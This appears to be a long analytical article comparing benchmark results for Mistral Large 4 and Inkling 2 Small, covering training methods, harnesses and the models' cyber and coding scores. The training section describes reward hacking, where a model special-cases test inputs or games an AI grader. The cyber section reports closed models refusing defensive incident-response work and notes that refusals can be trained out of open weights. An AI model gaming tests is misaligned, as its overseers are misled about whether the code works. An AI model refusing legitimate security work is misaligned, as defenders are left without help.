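The preview opened on 6 October. Franzen reported that Mistral planned to publish the weights on 27 October, after about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity companies and government authorities. Mistral itself had promised only to publish them by the end of the month, and it did so on 29 October. Some testers had a version with weaker moderation and stronger cyber capabilities, so they could look for dangerous behaviour that the public preview would have blocked.

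In its release announcement, Mistral credits three more weeks of reinforcement learning with "massive improvements" in coding and defensive cybersecurity, and says the gains are still accelerating. The released version scores 26 on the Intelligence Index, one point more than the preview, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, a page that ranks the company's models.

The gain in speed is larger. Artificial Analysis measured an average of 24.9 minutes per index task for the preview and 15.0 minutes for the released model, a reduction of 40%. Some of that could come from faster servers, but *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral made the high-effort mode 50% more efficient after early testers asked for more control over the model's reasoning time. The efficiency gain mattered commercially because Artificial Analysis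 had found that the preview cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar intelligence.

Mistral added the low and medium modes at the same testers' request. At medium effort, Mistral Large 4 scores 23 and takes 11.3 minutes per task. It therefore led Muse Spark Open, which scores 25, only on its highest setting, and by one point. If Artificial Analysis had kept version 4.3 for another week, the same one-point improvement would probably have produced a tie at 39.

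Mistral Large 4 clearly improves on Mistral's earlier models, the best of which, Mistral Medium 3.5, scores 5 on the index. Maier notes that Mistral's model card describes the new model as the best open-weight model from the West but places it behind the leading Chinese ones. He counted it tenth of 23 models in one Artificial Analysis comparison, and considers it a real jump for Mistral and "mid-pack overall".

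For people who want to run it themselves, Mistral also released a quantised version, which stores each parameter less precisely to save memory. Stanciuc reports that this version runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips, which a medium-sized company or a university department could afford, though most individuals could not.

### The claim to be best at coding

Mistral called the released model the "best open-weight model for coding". It based this mainly on three measures, on two of which it reported a narrow lead:

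| Open-weight model | FrontierCode 2.0, run by Cognition | Terminal-Bench 4.0, Coding Agent Index |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 19.7% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 31% |
| GLM-5.3 | 17.8% | 40% |
| Beam 1.0 | 2.9% | 3% |

These leads are too small to mean much. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks, so 0.4 percentage points is about half a task. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66, so one point is less than one task. Nolan more accurately calls the Terminal-Bench result a tie. The table does show that Mistral Large 4 had caught up with the best Chinese open-weight models on tests where Beam got almost nothing right.

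The third measure is the Coding Agent Index, also from Artificial Analysis, which tests models on complete software engineering tasks. It is separate from the coding category of the Intelligence Index. At the time of the preview, Mistral reported results on the index's three components: 61.7% on DeepSWE, which tests software engineering; 59.4% on SWE-Atlas-QnA, which tests understanding of an existing codebase; and 28.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Their average is 49.8%, the same as the overall score Mistral gave, so the three tests evidently count equally.

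The released model scores 48%. Mistral describes this as "effectively tied" with GLM-5.3, which it names as the leading open-weight model on that index, but Nolan reports Mistral as saying that its model narrowly beats all other open models there. Mistral's written statement is probably the accurate one because it is less flattering to the company. Mistral Large 4 was second by a very small margin on the only one of these measures that combines several kinds of coding work.

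Mistral Large 4 reached its result with 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3 on average. A coding agent may run for hours and use millions of tokens on one job, so a company that pays for its own chips could do nearly twice as much work with them if both models needed the same computation per token. The amounts are not quite the same, because they depend on each model's number of active parameters. This efficiency is a stronger argument for the model than a half-task lead on FrontierCode.

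Mistral also had the data company Surge AI show programmers pairs of answers without telling them which model had written which. The programmers preferred Mistral Large 4 to GLM-5.3 and to Kimi K3 on 64% of prompts, and to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 56%. They preferred it to Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, on only 22%. Although the comparison was blind, Mistral commissioned it, and a lab that had lost might well not have published the result.

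Artificial Analysis' own run of FrontierCode counts against the claim. It measured DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 28%, well above the 19% Cognition found. Mistral Large 4 doesn't seem to have benefited similarly. It scores 18.9 in the coding category of the Intelligence Index, which combines FrontierCode (60%) with Terminal-Bench (40%). Since it scores 25% on Terminal-Bench, its FrontierCode result must be about 15%. Mistral Large 4 is therefore far behind DeepSeek's model in Artificial Analysis' tests, although it is slightly ahead in Cognition's.

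A fair version of Mistral's claim would be that on 29 October its model was one of the three or so best open-weight models for coding that anyone could download, and that it used the fewest tokens of those at the top of the Coding Agent Index. The download condition excludes Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which leads Terminal-Bench 4.0 but was still pending release.

### Why Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives both 41% and 25%

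The released model scores 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index and 25% on the same test in its Intelligence Index. The difference is not a simple misprint. If the Intelligence Index figure were 41%, a coding result of 18.9 would leave only about 4% for FrontierCode, far below the score Cognition gives the model.

The most likely cause is the harness, which controls a model's tools, how command output is presented to the model, what happens when its working memory fills up, and when the attempt ends. Each result in the Coding Agent Index is for a model and a harness together. Mistral said in its October announcement that its scores came from a harness that was not yet public, while for the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis runs every model the same way so that it can compare them.

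When Thinking Machines trained Inkling, it used a variety of harnesses and randomly changed the available tools so that the model would depend less on any particular setup. A model trained mostly in one environment can learn habits that don't work in others.

The preview's results fit this explanation. It scored 28% on Terminal-Bench in Mistral's announcement and 27% in the Intelligence Index in mid-October, so the harness made almost no difference at that point. After three more weeks of reinforcement learning, Mistral's figure had risen to 41%, while the index's figure was 25%, or about one task lower. The extra training seems to have helped a lot in the coding harness and not at all in the general one. This would also explain why the overall index score rose so little. If the 13-point gain had carried over, it would have added 1.3 points to the Intelligence Index by itself.

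That reading rests on only four numbers, and the source of one, the preview's 28% on Terminal-Bench, is unclear. Mistral's first announcement attributes the preview's coding scores to private tests by Artificial Analysis, but a chart in its second labels the 28% as self-reported. The released model also scored lower than the preview on the overall Coding Agent Index, 48% against 49.8%, even though its Terminal-Bench score was 13 points higher. If the index still averages the same three tests, the average of the other two must have fallen from about 61% to 52%. Three weeks of extra coding practice are unlikely to have caused that drop. More probably, the set-up changed between the two measurements, which may also explain part of the rise from 28% to 41%.

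The 41% is a reasonable figure for someone who plans to use Mistral Large 4 as a coding agent in a harness that suits it. The right figure for comparing it with other models in the Intelligence Index is 25%. Inkling 2 Small scores 13% there, so the gap is 12 points. Comparing that 13% with the 41% would mix two rankings and give a gap of 28 points.

### The Cyber Index and models that refuse

Mistral also made a large claim about cybersecurity when Stock told Nolan that the model was now the best open-weight model "on cyber in particular and coding". As evidence, he could point to the Cyber Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) had launched on 25 September with IBM, Nvidia and two smaller companies. The index combines three benchmarks that test how well AI agents find and fix vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers exploit.

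Mistral Large 4 scores 51 on this index, one point more than the preview. Mistral's own chart puts it third among open-weight models:

| Open-weight model | Cyber Index | CyberGym-E2E |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57 | 76% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 56 | 79% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 51 | 79% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 50 | 74% |
| GLM-5.3 | 36 | 29% |

Both of the models above it are Chinese, so Stock's statement is wrong as worded. The October announcement's narrower claim, that Mistral Large 4 leads the open-weight models from outside China by a wide margin, is better supported. Beam, the only other non-Chinese model in the chart, scores 34.

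In CyberGym-E2E, one of the three benchmarks in the index, the model has to find a memory-safety bug in an open-source program, trigger it to prove that it is real, and repair it. A memory-safety bug is a mistake that lets a program read or write parts of memory it should not touch. The preview scored 82%, which Mistral advertised as the highest result of any model. The released model scores 79%, the same as MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

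Several of the strongest closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, score close to zero on CyberGym-E2E because they refuse to do the task. Mistral acknowledges this and presents it as an advantage of its own model. Maier concludes more cautiously that the record partly reflects refusal policy, not only skill. The same caution applies to Mistral's statement that the preview ranked among the world's top five models on the Cyber Index, because a near-zero score on one of the three tests lowers the average of any model that refuses.

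CyberGym-E2E has a large effect on the index, even among open-weight models. GLM-5.3 is 15 points behind Mistral Large 4 on the index and 50 points behind on CyberGym-E2E. If the index's three benchmarks count equally, the CyberGym-E2E gap alone would put GLM-5.3 almost 17 index points behind, so it must score slightly higher than Mistral Large 4 on the other two combined.

Still, a model that refuses is of no use to someone who needs the work done. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, Hugging Face's staff tried to use Anthropic's models to respond. Nolan reports that these refused much of the work because of their safety rules, and that the team switched to an open model from Z.ai. Defenders often have to do the same things as attackers, at least until they have proved that a flaw exists, and a cautious model can't easily tell the two apart.

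Mistral reports that Mistral Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, averaged over three collections of harmful prompts, compared with 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3 and 84% for Gemma 4. Those prompts are openly harmful, whereas a competent attacker would describe the job as routine security testing. Maier says Mistral has already seen some cyber misuse of the model on its own service and is adjusting the safeguards.

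Mistral can keep adjusting the refusals on its own servers, but not in the copies people have downloaded since 29 October. Anyone with the weights and some skill can train the refusals away, and none of the refusal rates measures how hard that would be.

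## 5 November 2026: how Inkling 2 Small was built and trained

Thinking Machines launched Inkling 2 Small fourteen weeks after Inkling Small. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, the older model scores 13 and the newer one 31. The company credits improvements at every step of its training process. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain which steps mattered, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

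### What changed from Inkling Small

박 (2026), in *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저*, a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, compared the two designs. The comparison draws on the model card, which is the technical description a developer publishes with a model, and on the public example code for Tinker:

| | Inkling Small | Inkling 2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 276 billion | 594 billion |
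| Active parameters | 12 billion | 17 billion |
| Layers | 42 | 48 |
| Experts used for each token | 6 of 256, plus 2 shared | 8 of 384 |
| Input | Text, images, audio | Text, images |
| Image processing | No separate encoder | Encoder with 292 million parameters |
| Tokenizer | O200kBase | H200kBase |
| Maximum context | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Number formats | BF16, MXFP8, NVFP4 | MXFP8, NVFP4 |

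Thinking Machines more than doubled the total parameter count but raised the active count by only about 40%, so most of the added parameters are in experts that are inactive for any given token.

Both models mix local and global attention. Attention is the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Local layers use only nearby tokens, while global layers use the whole context, which is everything the model can process at once. In a million-token context, a global layer may have to relate the last token to 999,999 others, so making some layers local saves a lot of computation on long tasks.

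Image handling changed more. Inkling Small cut a picture into squares of 40 by 40 pixels, passed each through a small four-layer network and fed the results into the main model alongside the text. Inkling 2 Small first analyses the picture with a separate network called a vision encoder. Thinking Machines based it on Perception Encoder, a design that Bolya and colleagues published in 2025. The encoder works on squares of 20 by 20 pixels and then pools them two by two, so the main model still gets about one item for every 40 by 40 pixels. But the encoder processes the picture in finer detail, which should help with small print and thin lines.

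Inkling 2 Small can't take audio, which Thinking Machines lists among the model's limitations. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) describes the earlier model as accepting text, images and audio, so anyone who built a voice application on that model can't simply upgrade. 박 notes that the company did not explain why it dropped audio. On its Inkling family page, the company still offers the 975-billion-parameter Inkling for audio work.

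Thinking Machines also replaced the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, without mentioning it in the announcement or the model card. 박 found the change in Tinker's code and tested it on Korean text, which needed about 31% more tokens than with Inkling Small, so a context of the same length holds about 24% less Korean. At Tinker's prices, reading and generating Korean through the training interface still costs less than with Inkling Small, but training on Korean and ordinary hosted use cost more. The Intelligence Index is almost entirely in English, so the change doesn't affect the score of 31.

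TrustList's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026), an entry in a software directory, reports that Thinking Machines used a context of 256,000 tokens for reinforcement learning, so that stage covered at most about a quarter of the model's stated million-token context. It also reports that Tinker prices the model for contexts of 64,000 and 256,000 tokens. The model may work well beyond 256,000 tokens, but someone who wants to load a 900,000-token codebase should test it first.

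### Why Thinking Machines calls it small

Thinking Machines describes Inkling 2 Small as one of a range of model sizes, with others to follow. The next one came on 20 November. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) presents a model that runs on a laptop and has 26.4 billion parameters, 3.4 billion of them active. It runs its middle layers three times for every token to get better performance from those parameters. It scores 48.2% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, compared with 72.1% for Inkling 2 Small.

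Small is therefore 22 times the size of Mini, and its name makes sense only if a larger second-generation model is on the way. For now, the labels are confusing. On the family page, Thinking Machines calls Small its "most capable model" and the first Inkling its "largest model".

### Pre-training with four-bit numbers

Thinking Machines says it made pre-training, the long first stage of learning from text, more efficient. One way was to do part of the arithmetic with numbers only four bits long. Jack Cook explains this in detail in the company's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training*, published on 13 November.

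Four bits can represent only 16 values. Thinking Machines used Nvidia's NVFP4 format, which compensates by giving each block of 16 numbers a shared eight-bit scale, for an average of (16 × 4 + 8) ÷ 16 = 4.5 bits per number. MXFP8, the eight-bit alternative, averages 8.25 bits, and the older BF16 format takes 16. Nvidia's GB300 chips can perform 15 quadrillion operations a second in NVFP4, three times as many as in MXFP8 and six times as many as in BF16.

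This speed comes with rounding error. Suppose the true value is 3.2 and the nearest values the format can represent are 3 and 4. Ordinary rounding always gives 3. One such error is harmless, but a hundred of them add up to 20 because they are all in the same direction. Stochastic rounding instead picks 3 with a probability of 80% and 4 with a probability of 20%, so the average is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.2. Individual errors can be larger, but over many roundings they tend to cancel.

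Whether this matters depends on the type of pass. In a forward pass, the model processes text and makes its predictions. In a backward pass, the training software works out how to change each weight. Backward passes average over many tokens, so random errors mostly cancel out, but a consistent bias builds up from one training step to the next. Thinking Machines Lab therefore used four-bit numbers only for forward passes in the expert layers, and eight-bit numbers with stochastic rounding for backward passes.

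In the company's largest jobs, this was 8% faster in pre-training than using eight-bit numbers throughout, and 20% faster in reinforcement learning. A pre-training run that would have taken 54 days takes 50. The pre-training gain is far smaller than the threefold difference in chip speed because much of the work still runs in eight bits and the chips also spend time exchanging data. Reinforcement learning gains more because the model generates tens of thousands of tokens in each attempt and has to load weights from memory for each one, which is faster with shorter numbers.

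Developers often train at higher precision and compress the weights afterwards, which can make the model somewhat less accurate. Thinking Machines used the same formats from the start of pre-training to the last step of reinforcement learning, so people who download the four-bit version get the model as it was trained. Cook says it is the largest model the company knows of trained this way.

RigBase's *Best home rig for Inkling 2 Small*, which collects measurements from home users, lists the four-bit file at about 393 gigabytes, a third less than at one byte per parameter. The fastest machine listed, an Apple M3 Ultra desktop, generates 31.6 tokens a second with another four-bit version. At that speed, generating the 150,000 tokens of an average Intelligence Index task would take about 80 minutes.

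### Reinforcement learning on long coding tasks

After pre-training, Thinking Machines put Inkling 2 Small through what it calls a "large, unified RL run" (RL is reinforcement learning). "Unified" presumably means that the model practised coding, office work, vision and reasoning together. The earlier Inkling Small had learned in stages, first from the larger Inkling and then through two weeks of practice on code. Training a model on one skill after another can make it worse at the earlier ones, so combining them is a sensible choice.

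The run included hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. Developers generate many such tasks by computer to get enough of them, and Thinking Machines says it improved the quality of its synthetic coding data. The model worked on the tasks in several harnesses and with several methods of context compaction. When a job outgrows the context, the harness compacts it by replacing the older part of the record with something shorter, such as a summary. Harnesses do this differently, and a model trained with only one method may lose track of its work under another.

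Thinking Machines Lab had already trained the first Inkling in several harnesses, yet its successor, Inkling Small, scores only 5% on FrontierCode. Such training is therefore not enough to produce a strong coding agent. It may still explain why Inkling 2 Small performs well on FrontierCode in Stirrup, Artificial Analysis's own harness, unless the model was also trained in Stirrup. By contrast, Mistral Large 4's large gain on Terminal-Bench appeared in only one of two harnesses.

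Thinking Machines also changed how it graded the attempts. In coding tasks, the reward usually depends only on software tests. Suppose a task asks for a function that converts dates between formats, and the tests try five dates. A model could write a special case for each of the five and pass without solving the problem. Reinforcement learning would then make the model more likely to do this again.

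For many tasks, Thinking Machines added an AI grader that judged the model's approach as well as whether its code passed. Such a grader could mark down the five special cases, or a repair that leaves the same fault in a parallel part of the program, which is the kind of flaw FrontierCode penalises. But the grader is also a model, and training favours whatever the grader scores highly, even if that is bad code with a tidy explanation. Keeping the software tests reduces this risk, since the code still has to work.

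Thinking Machines also tested early versions with real users on OpenCode, a coding agent, under the name Fledge-Alpha. The company says the finished model follows instructions better than Inkling, considers changes carefully and checks its work without being asked. These are impressions rather than measurements, though a trial with outside programmers is a reasonable way to form them.

### The results Thinking Machines chose to show

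The announcement compares Inkling 2 Small with four other open-weight models on six tests of coding and "autoresearch", meaning research on AI that AI agents do themselves:

| Test | Inkling 2 Small | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 Flash | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 25.4% | 28.5% | 17.3% | 14.2% | 7.6% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 72.1% | 77.0% | 68.5% | 63.4% | 60.0% |
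| SWE-bench Pro v2 (Hard) | 86.3% | – | 88.2% | – | 82.4% |
| Vibe Code Bench v1.1 | 81.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 30.8% | 76.2% |
| PostTrainBench v1.2 | 31.9% | 30.5% | 31.5% | 36.8% | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 5.7% | 12.9% | 8.1% | 4.8% | 1.9% |

Inkling 2 Small comes second in four of the six rows and third in Terminal-Bench-Science and Vibe Code Bench, where models build whole applications from a description. Companies don't often publish a table in which their own model never comes first, which makes this one easier to believe. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats Inkling 2 Small on four of the five tests for which both have a score. The exception is PostTrainBench, which measures how well an agent can improve another language model by further training. GLM-5.3 Flash is well ahead of both on that test.

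Some of the gaps are tiny. On the hard part of SWE-bench Pro, in which models repair real software projects, Kimi K3 solved 45 of only 51 tasks and Inkling 2 Small solved 44. On PostTrainBench, Inkling 2 Small leads Kimi K3 by a negligible 0.4 percentage points.

Meta's Muse Spark Open is the only other model in the table from outside China. Inkling 2 Small outscores it on every test they share, by about 18 points on FrontierCode and by 4 to 12 on the others. This is better evidence that Inkling 2 Small leads open-weight models from outside China than any comparison with a Chinese model would be.

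Thinking Machines left Mistral Large 4, the model that Inkling 2 Small was about to displace, out of the comparison. It is unlikely to have done so to hide a defeat on these tests, because including Mistral Large 4 would probably have made Inkling 2 Small look better. Mistral Large 4 scored 19.7% on FrontierCode in Cognition's run and about 15% in Artificial Analysis's. Mistral reported 61.7% on DeepSWE for the preview, possibly on a different version of the test.

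At least two of the rows seem to come from outside the company. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science figures match Artificial Analysis's to within rounding, while Cognition's FrontierCode figure is nine points lower. All five Terminal-Bench-Science results correspond to a whole number of successes out of 210, the number of attempts in Artificial Analysis's version of the test. By that count, Inkling 2 Small succeeded 12 times and GLM-5.3 Flash 10 times.

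### Making graphics chips run faster

Thinking Machines did include Mistral Large 4 in a separate test called PMPP-Hard. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip, and the test asks a model to optimise 69 of them. Each model made four independent attempts with a budget of ten hours:

| Model | Tasks solved, average of four attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 60.5 |
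| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 |
| Kimi K3 | 55.75 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55.25 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 54.25 |
| GLM-5.3 | 52.5 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 50.25 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42 |

Over all four attempts, Inkling 2 Small solved 217 of a possible 276 and Mistral Large 4 solved 201. Luck could account for part of the gap, but Inkling 2 Small also did better on FrontierCode, and it uses about a third as many active parameters as Mistral Large 4.

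The company also measured how early the solutions came, by adding up the number of tasks solved over the ten hours. A model that solved all 69 immediately would score 690 task-hours. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 500 and Inkling 2 Small 494, although Opus had solved nearly six more tasks by the end. Inkling 2 Small must have been ahead for part of the time before Opus passed it. Someone who can give an agent only a few hours may see little difference between them on this kind of work.

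The launch page also has four demonstrations: a city-building game, an emulated PC written in Python that boots Linux, an animated film of paper cranes, and a video walk-through made from a floor plan. They show how the model can use its new vision encoder to check its visual output and correct faults. The caption to the crane film, for example, mentions a revision to the water and the chimney. The demonstrations are weak evidence because the company picked them and a viewer can't tell how many failures came before.

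### Results that appear only in the model card

박 counted 17 rows in the model card's results table that are missing from the announcement. They include Terminal-Bench 4.0, SWE-bench Verified, AutomationBench, GPQA Diamond and BrowseComp. On the first two, Inkling 2 Small scores lower than both GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

The most important omission from the announcement's coding table is Terminal-Bench 4.0, a widely used coding test. Inkling 2 Small scores 13.1% on it, which matches the 13% that Artificial Analysis measured and is about half of Mistral Large 4's 25% in the same index. Mistral had based much of its coding claim on this test a week earlier. Inkling 2 Small is second or third in every row of the table, so a reader would not learn from it that the model does badly on Terminal-Bench.

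But the selection didn't simply hide weak results. Thinking Machines also left AutomationBench to the model card, even though Artificial Analysis found that the score on its own version of the test had risen from 5% to 46%, one of the largest gains on any benchmark.

Inkling 2 Small scores 82.2% on SWE-bench Verified, an older public test of repairing software. Thinking Machines Lab had reported more than 80% for Inkling Small, so the score rose by about two points at most in fourteen weeks, while the FrontierCode score rose by twenty. The older test had little room left for improvement, so the two generations look about equally good at programming if it is the only measure used.

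### Which changes explain the rise from 13 to 31

Nearly everything about the model changed between July and November, so comparing the two finished models can't isolate the effect of any single change. A clean experiment would train the same model twice with one difference, which is very expensive at this size. But the results make some explanations unlikely.

Four-bit arithmetic is the best-documented change but probably one of the least important for the score. An 8% saving in time allows about 8% more pre-training, which is very unlikely to more than double a score. The vision encoder can't account for much of the gain either, because Inkling Small could already accept images and the index tests them mainly through 272 HLE-Diamond questions worth 2.7 points in total.

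The effect of the larger number of parameters is harder to judge. Artificial Analysis found that accuracy on the factual questions of AA-Omniscience rose only from 32% to 34%, although more parameters should help most with stored facts. The new model declines more questions, so its accuracy may somewhat understate what it knows. Even so, the big gains are in long tasks with tools, where the model has to plan, try things and check them.

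Inkling 2 Small also works much longer on each task. When Thinking Machines launched Inkling Small, it estimated the arithmetic behind an answer as 2 × active parameters × tokens generated. With Artificial Analysis's token counts, this gives:

- Inkling Small: 2 × 12 billion × 37,000 ≈ 0.9 quadrillion operations per task
- Inkling 2 Small: 2 × 17 billion × 150,000 ≈ 5.1 quadrillion operations per task

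So the new model does nearly six times as much arithmetic per task, and the cost per task has risen by almost the same factor, from $0.20 to $1.18. Part of the 18-point gain therefore comes from extra computation that the customer pays for on every task. That part also depends on training, because a model that hasn't learned to make good use of a long attempt mostly uses the extra tokens to repeat mistakes.

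That leaves reinforcement learning as the most likely main cause, and Thinking Machines also gives it much of the credit. The results seem to vary by subject rather than by grading method. Inkling 2 Small is good at changing and building software and poor at the more varied jobs in the two Terminal-Bench tests, perhaps because it had much less practice at them. The AI graders used in training judge code somewhat as FrontierCode does, which could explain why the model stands out on FrontierCode and does badly on Terminal-Bench, where only software tests count. But SWE-bench Pro also relies on software tests, and there the model was only one task behind Kimi K3.

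## Where the five-point difference comes from

Almost all of Inkling 2 Small's five-point lead comes from general knowledge, science and office work. Coding accounts for less than half a point, although Thinking Machines and Mistral both promote their models largely on coding.

The table below applies the index's weights to each model's results. For Mistral Large 4, these are the category results that Raschka calculated from Artificial Analysis's figures:

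| Category | Inkling 2 Small, index points | Mistral Large 4, index points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 10.0 | 7.9 | +2.0 |
| Science | 4.3 to 5.5 | 3.3 | +1.0 to +2.3 |
| Knowledge work | 10.4 to 11.7 | 10.2 | +0.3 to +1.5 |
| Coding | 5.1 | 4.7 | +0.4 |
| Total | 31 | 26 | +5 |

The science and knowledge work categories together give Inkling 2 Small a lead of about 2.5 points, so a larger lead in one means a smaller lead in the other.

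The same arithmetic gives a fairly good picture of the individual tests. Figures marked with a tilde are inferences from the category results, not published scores:

| Test | Inkling 2 Small | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 1527 Elo | ~1230 to 1450 Elo |
| AutomationBench-AA | 46% | 60% (preview) |
| GDP.pdf | ~8% to 33% | ~33% at most |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 25% | ~15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 13% | 25% |
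| Terminal-Bench-Science | 5.7% | ~10% at most |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | ~34% to 47% | ~18% to 33% |
| AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, combined | 39.8 | 31.7 |

The upper limit for GDP.pdf is the best score any model had when version 5 came out. The limit for Terminal-Bench-Science is a guess based on most open-weight models scoring under 10%.

### Why 56% on CritPt is the wrong number to use

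Artificial Analysis reported that Inkling 2 Small scored 56% on CritPt v2, the test of research-level physics, up from 34% for Inkling Small. The index counts only the 40 hardest of the test's 70 problems, and the 56% almost certainly covers all 70, so these are probably not the figures to put into the formula.

One reason is that the total would be too high. Without CritPt and GDP.pdf, Inkling 2 Small's results add up to 25.9 index points. A score of 56% on the hard subset would add 5.6, for a total of 31.5 before counting GDP.pdf. Inkling Small scored 8% on GDP.pdf even at a reduced effort setting, so the newer model presumably scores at least that, which would bring its index score to 32 after rounding. The 34% for Inkling Small would also make that model's total too high, at nearly 14 with three tests still to count, when its published score is 13.

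The other, more direct reason is that Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small*, a page of results for the older model at its "high" setting, lists 9.5% on the hard subset. The page can also be used to check the formula, since its results add up to 9.6 and the published index score at that setting is 10.

Inkling 2 Small scored 56% on the full set. If it had solved all 30 of the easier problems every time, it would have solved about 9 of the 40 hard ones, or 23%. It must have done better than that on the hard problems, because otherwise it would have needed a GDP.pdf score of over 50% to bring its total to 31. A hard-subset score of about 40% fits all of these figures. That would be close to the 45% scored by Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Artificial Analysis named the best open-weight model on this test when version 5 came out.

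Most of Inkling 2 Small's lead in science comes from CritPt. Terminal-Bench-Science adds only 0.9 points to the model's index score, so it can account for at most 0.9 points of the lead over Mistral Large 4.

### Coding is close to a tie

Going by Mistral's launch figures, Mistral Large 4 seems to be better at coding. Mistral reports that the model scored 19.7% on FrontierCode in a run by Cognition. Together with 25% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, that score would contribute 5.5 index points, a third of a point more than Inkling 2 Small's 5.1.

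But the index uses Artificial Analysis's own run of FrontierCode, in which Mistral Large 4 scored about 15%. With that figure, Inkling 2 Small is ahead by 0.4 points.

The coding scores are weak evidence of which model codes better, because large gaps on the two tests nearly cancel out. Inkling 2 Small leads by about 11 percentage points on FrontierCode and trails by 12 on Terminal-Bench. It has the higher coding score because FrontierCode counts for 60% of the category. If the two tests counted equally, Mistral Large 4 would lead by 19.9 to 19.3.

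Inkling 2 Small seems to be the more unusual of the two. Artificial Analysis notes a similar contrast with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a closed Anthropic model that scores 11% on FrontierCode and 30% on Terminal-Bench at medium effort. Mistral Large 4 also scores higher on Terminal-Bench than on FrontierCode, but the gap is smaller. A buyer who looks only at an average coding score would miss these differences.

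### Knowing when not to answer

The general category contributes about two points to the lead, and some of that probably comes from Inkling 2 Small declining more questions. It attempts 53% of the factual questions in AA-Omniscience, while Inkling Small attempted 77%. Its hallucination rate is 27%, down from Inkling Small's 61%, and that drop alone adds 1.7 points to its index score (34 × 0.05).

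Inkling 2 Small attempted 53% of the questions, down from Inkling Small's 77%, but its accuracy rose from 32% to 34%. A model can lower its hallucination rate by answering less, but if it declines questions at random, it also loses correct answers. If Inkling Small had cut its attempts to 53% at random, its accuracy would have dropped to about 22%.

On the 3,000 questions, the newer model gives about 60 more right answers and about 700 fewer wrong ones. It is evidently quite good at identifying which answers it would get wrong. That is useful, but people who ask it factual questions will get no answer almost half the time.

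Mistral Large 4's general result of 31.7 combines accuracy, hallucination and the HLE-Diamond exam questions, so it doesn't show which of the three puts the model behind. If Mistral Large 4 matched Inkling 2 Small on accuracy and HLE-Diamond, a hallucination rate of about 67% would explain the whole two-point gap. That rate is not far above Inkling 2 Small's, so the two models may have about the same knowledge, with Mistral Large 4 guessing more often. It is equally possible that Mistral Large 4 is worse at the exam questions.

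If Inkling 2 Small had Inkling Small's hallucination rate and nothing else changed, it would score about 29 and still lead overall.

### Office work: better documents, weaker automation

The two models are closer on knowledge work, where each seems to score higher on one test. Inkling 2 Small's rating of 1527 on AA-Briefcase, the test of long office projects, contributes 7.7 index points, a quarter of its total. Mistral Large 4's rating is probably at least 70 Elo points lower, assuming the released model still scores about 60% on AutomationBench-AA, as the preview did. If that score has fallen a lot, its Briefcase rating must be higher than this estimate, since the category result is fixed.

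Mistral Large 4 scores 60% on AutomationBench-AA, where models operate simulated business software, and Inkling 2 Small scores 46%. The test has a third of AA-Briefcase's weight, so this 14-point lead is worth only 0.7 index points.

Inkling 2 Small's Briefcase work is weakest on completeness. Artificial Analysis rates it 1634 for analytical quality and 1564 for presentation. The combined rating is lower than both, so the third component, the checklist of requirements, must have pulled it down. The model meets 50% of those requirements. A manager who receives a polished board presentation from it should still check that it includes everything they asked for.

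### The 18 points gained since Inkling Small

AA-Briefcase is also the largest single source of the improvement from 13 to 31:

| Test | Inkling Small | Inkling 2 Small | Index points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 912 Elo | 1527 Elo | 4.6 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 5% | 25% | 3.0 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 46% | 2.1 |
| HLE-Diamond | 12% | 29% | 1.7 |
| AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate | 61% | 27% | 1.7 |
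| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 32% | 34% | 0.2 |
| The other four tests together | – | – | about 4.7 |

Inkling 2 Small scores only 2.2 points on the two Terminal-Bench tests, so they can explain at most 2.2 of the last 4.7 points. The rest, at least 2.5 points, must come from CritPt and GDP.pdf.

The score on AutomationBench-AA rose ninefold, the largest relative increase, but the benchmark's low weight limits the effect. AA-Briefcase has more than twice the weight. On the usual Elo scale, the 615-point gap on that benchmark means that the newer model should win about 97% of comparisons with the older one.

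Much of Inkling 2 Small's gain in Briefcase rating reflects better work, since it met 50% of the requirements, up from 20% for Inkling Small. By contrast, when Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Inkling Small well above the first Inkling in July, it was mostly because the documents looked better, as the two models met almost the same share of requirements (20% and 19%).

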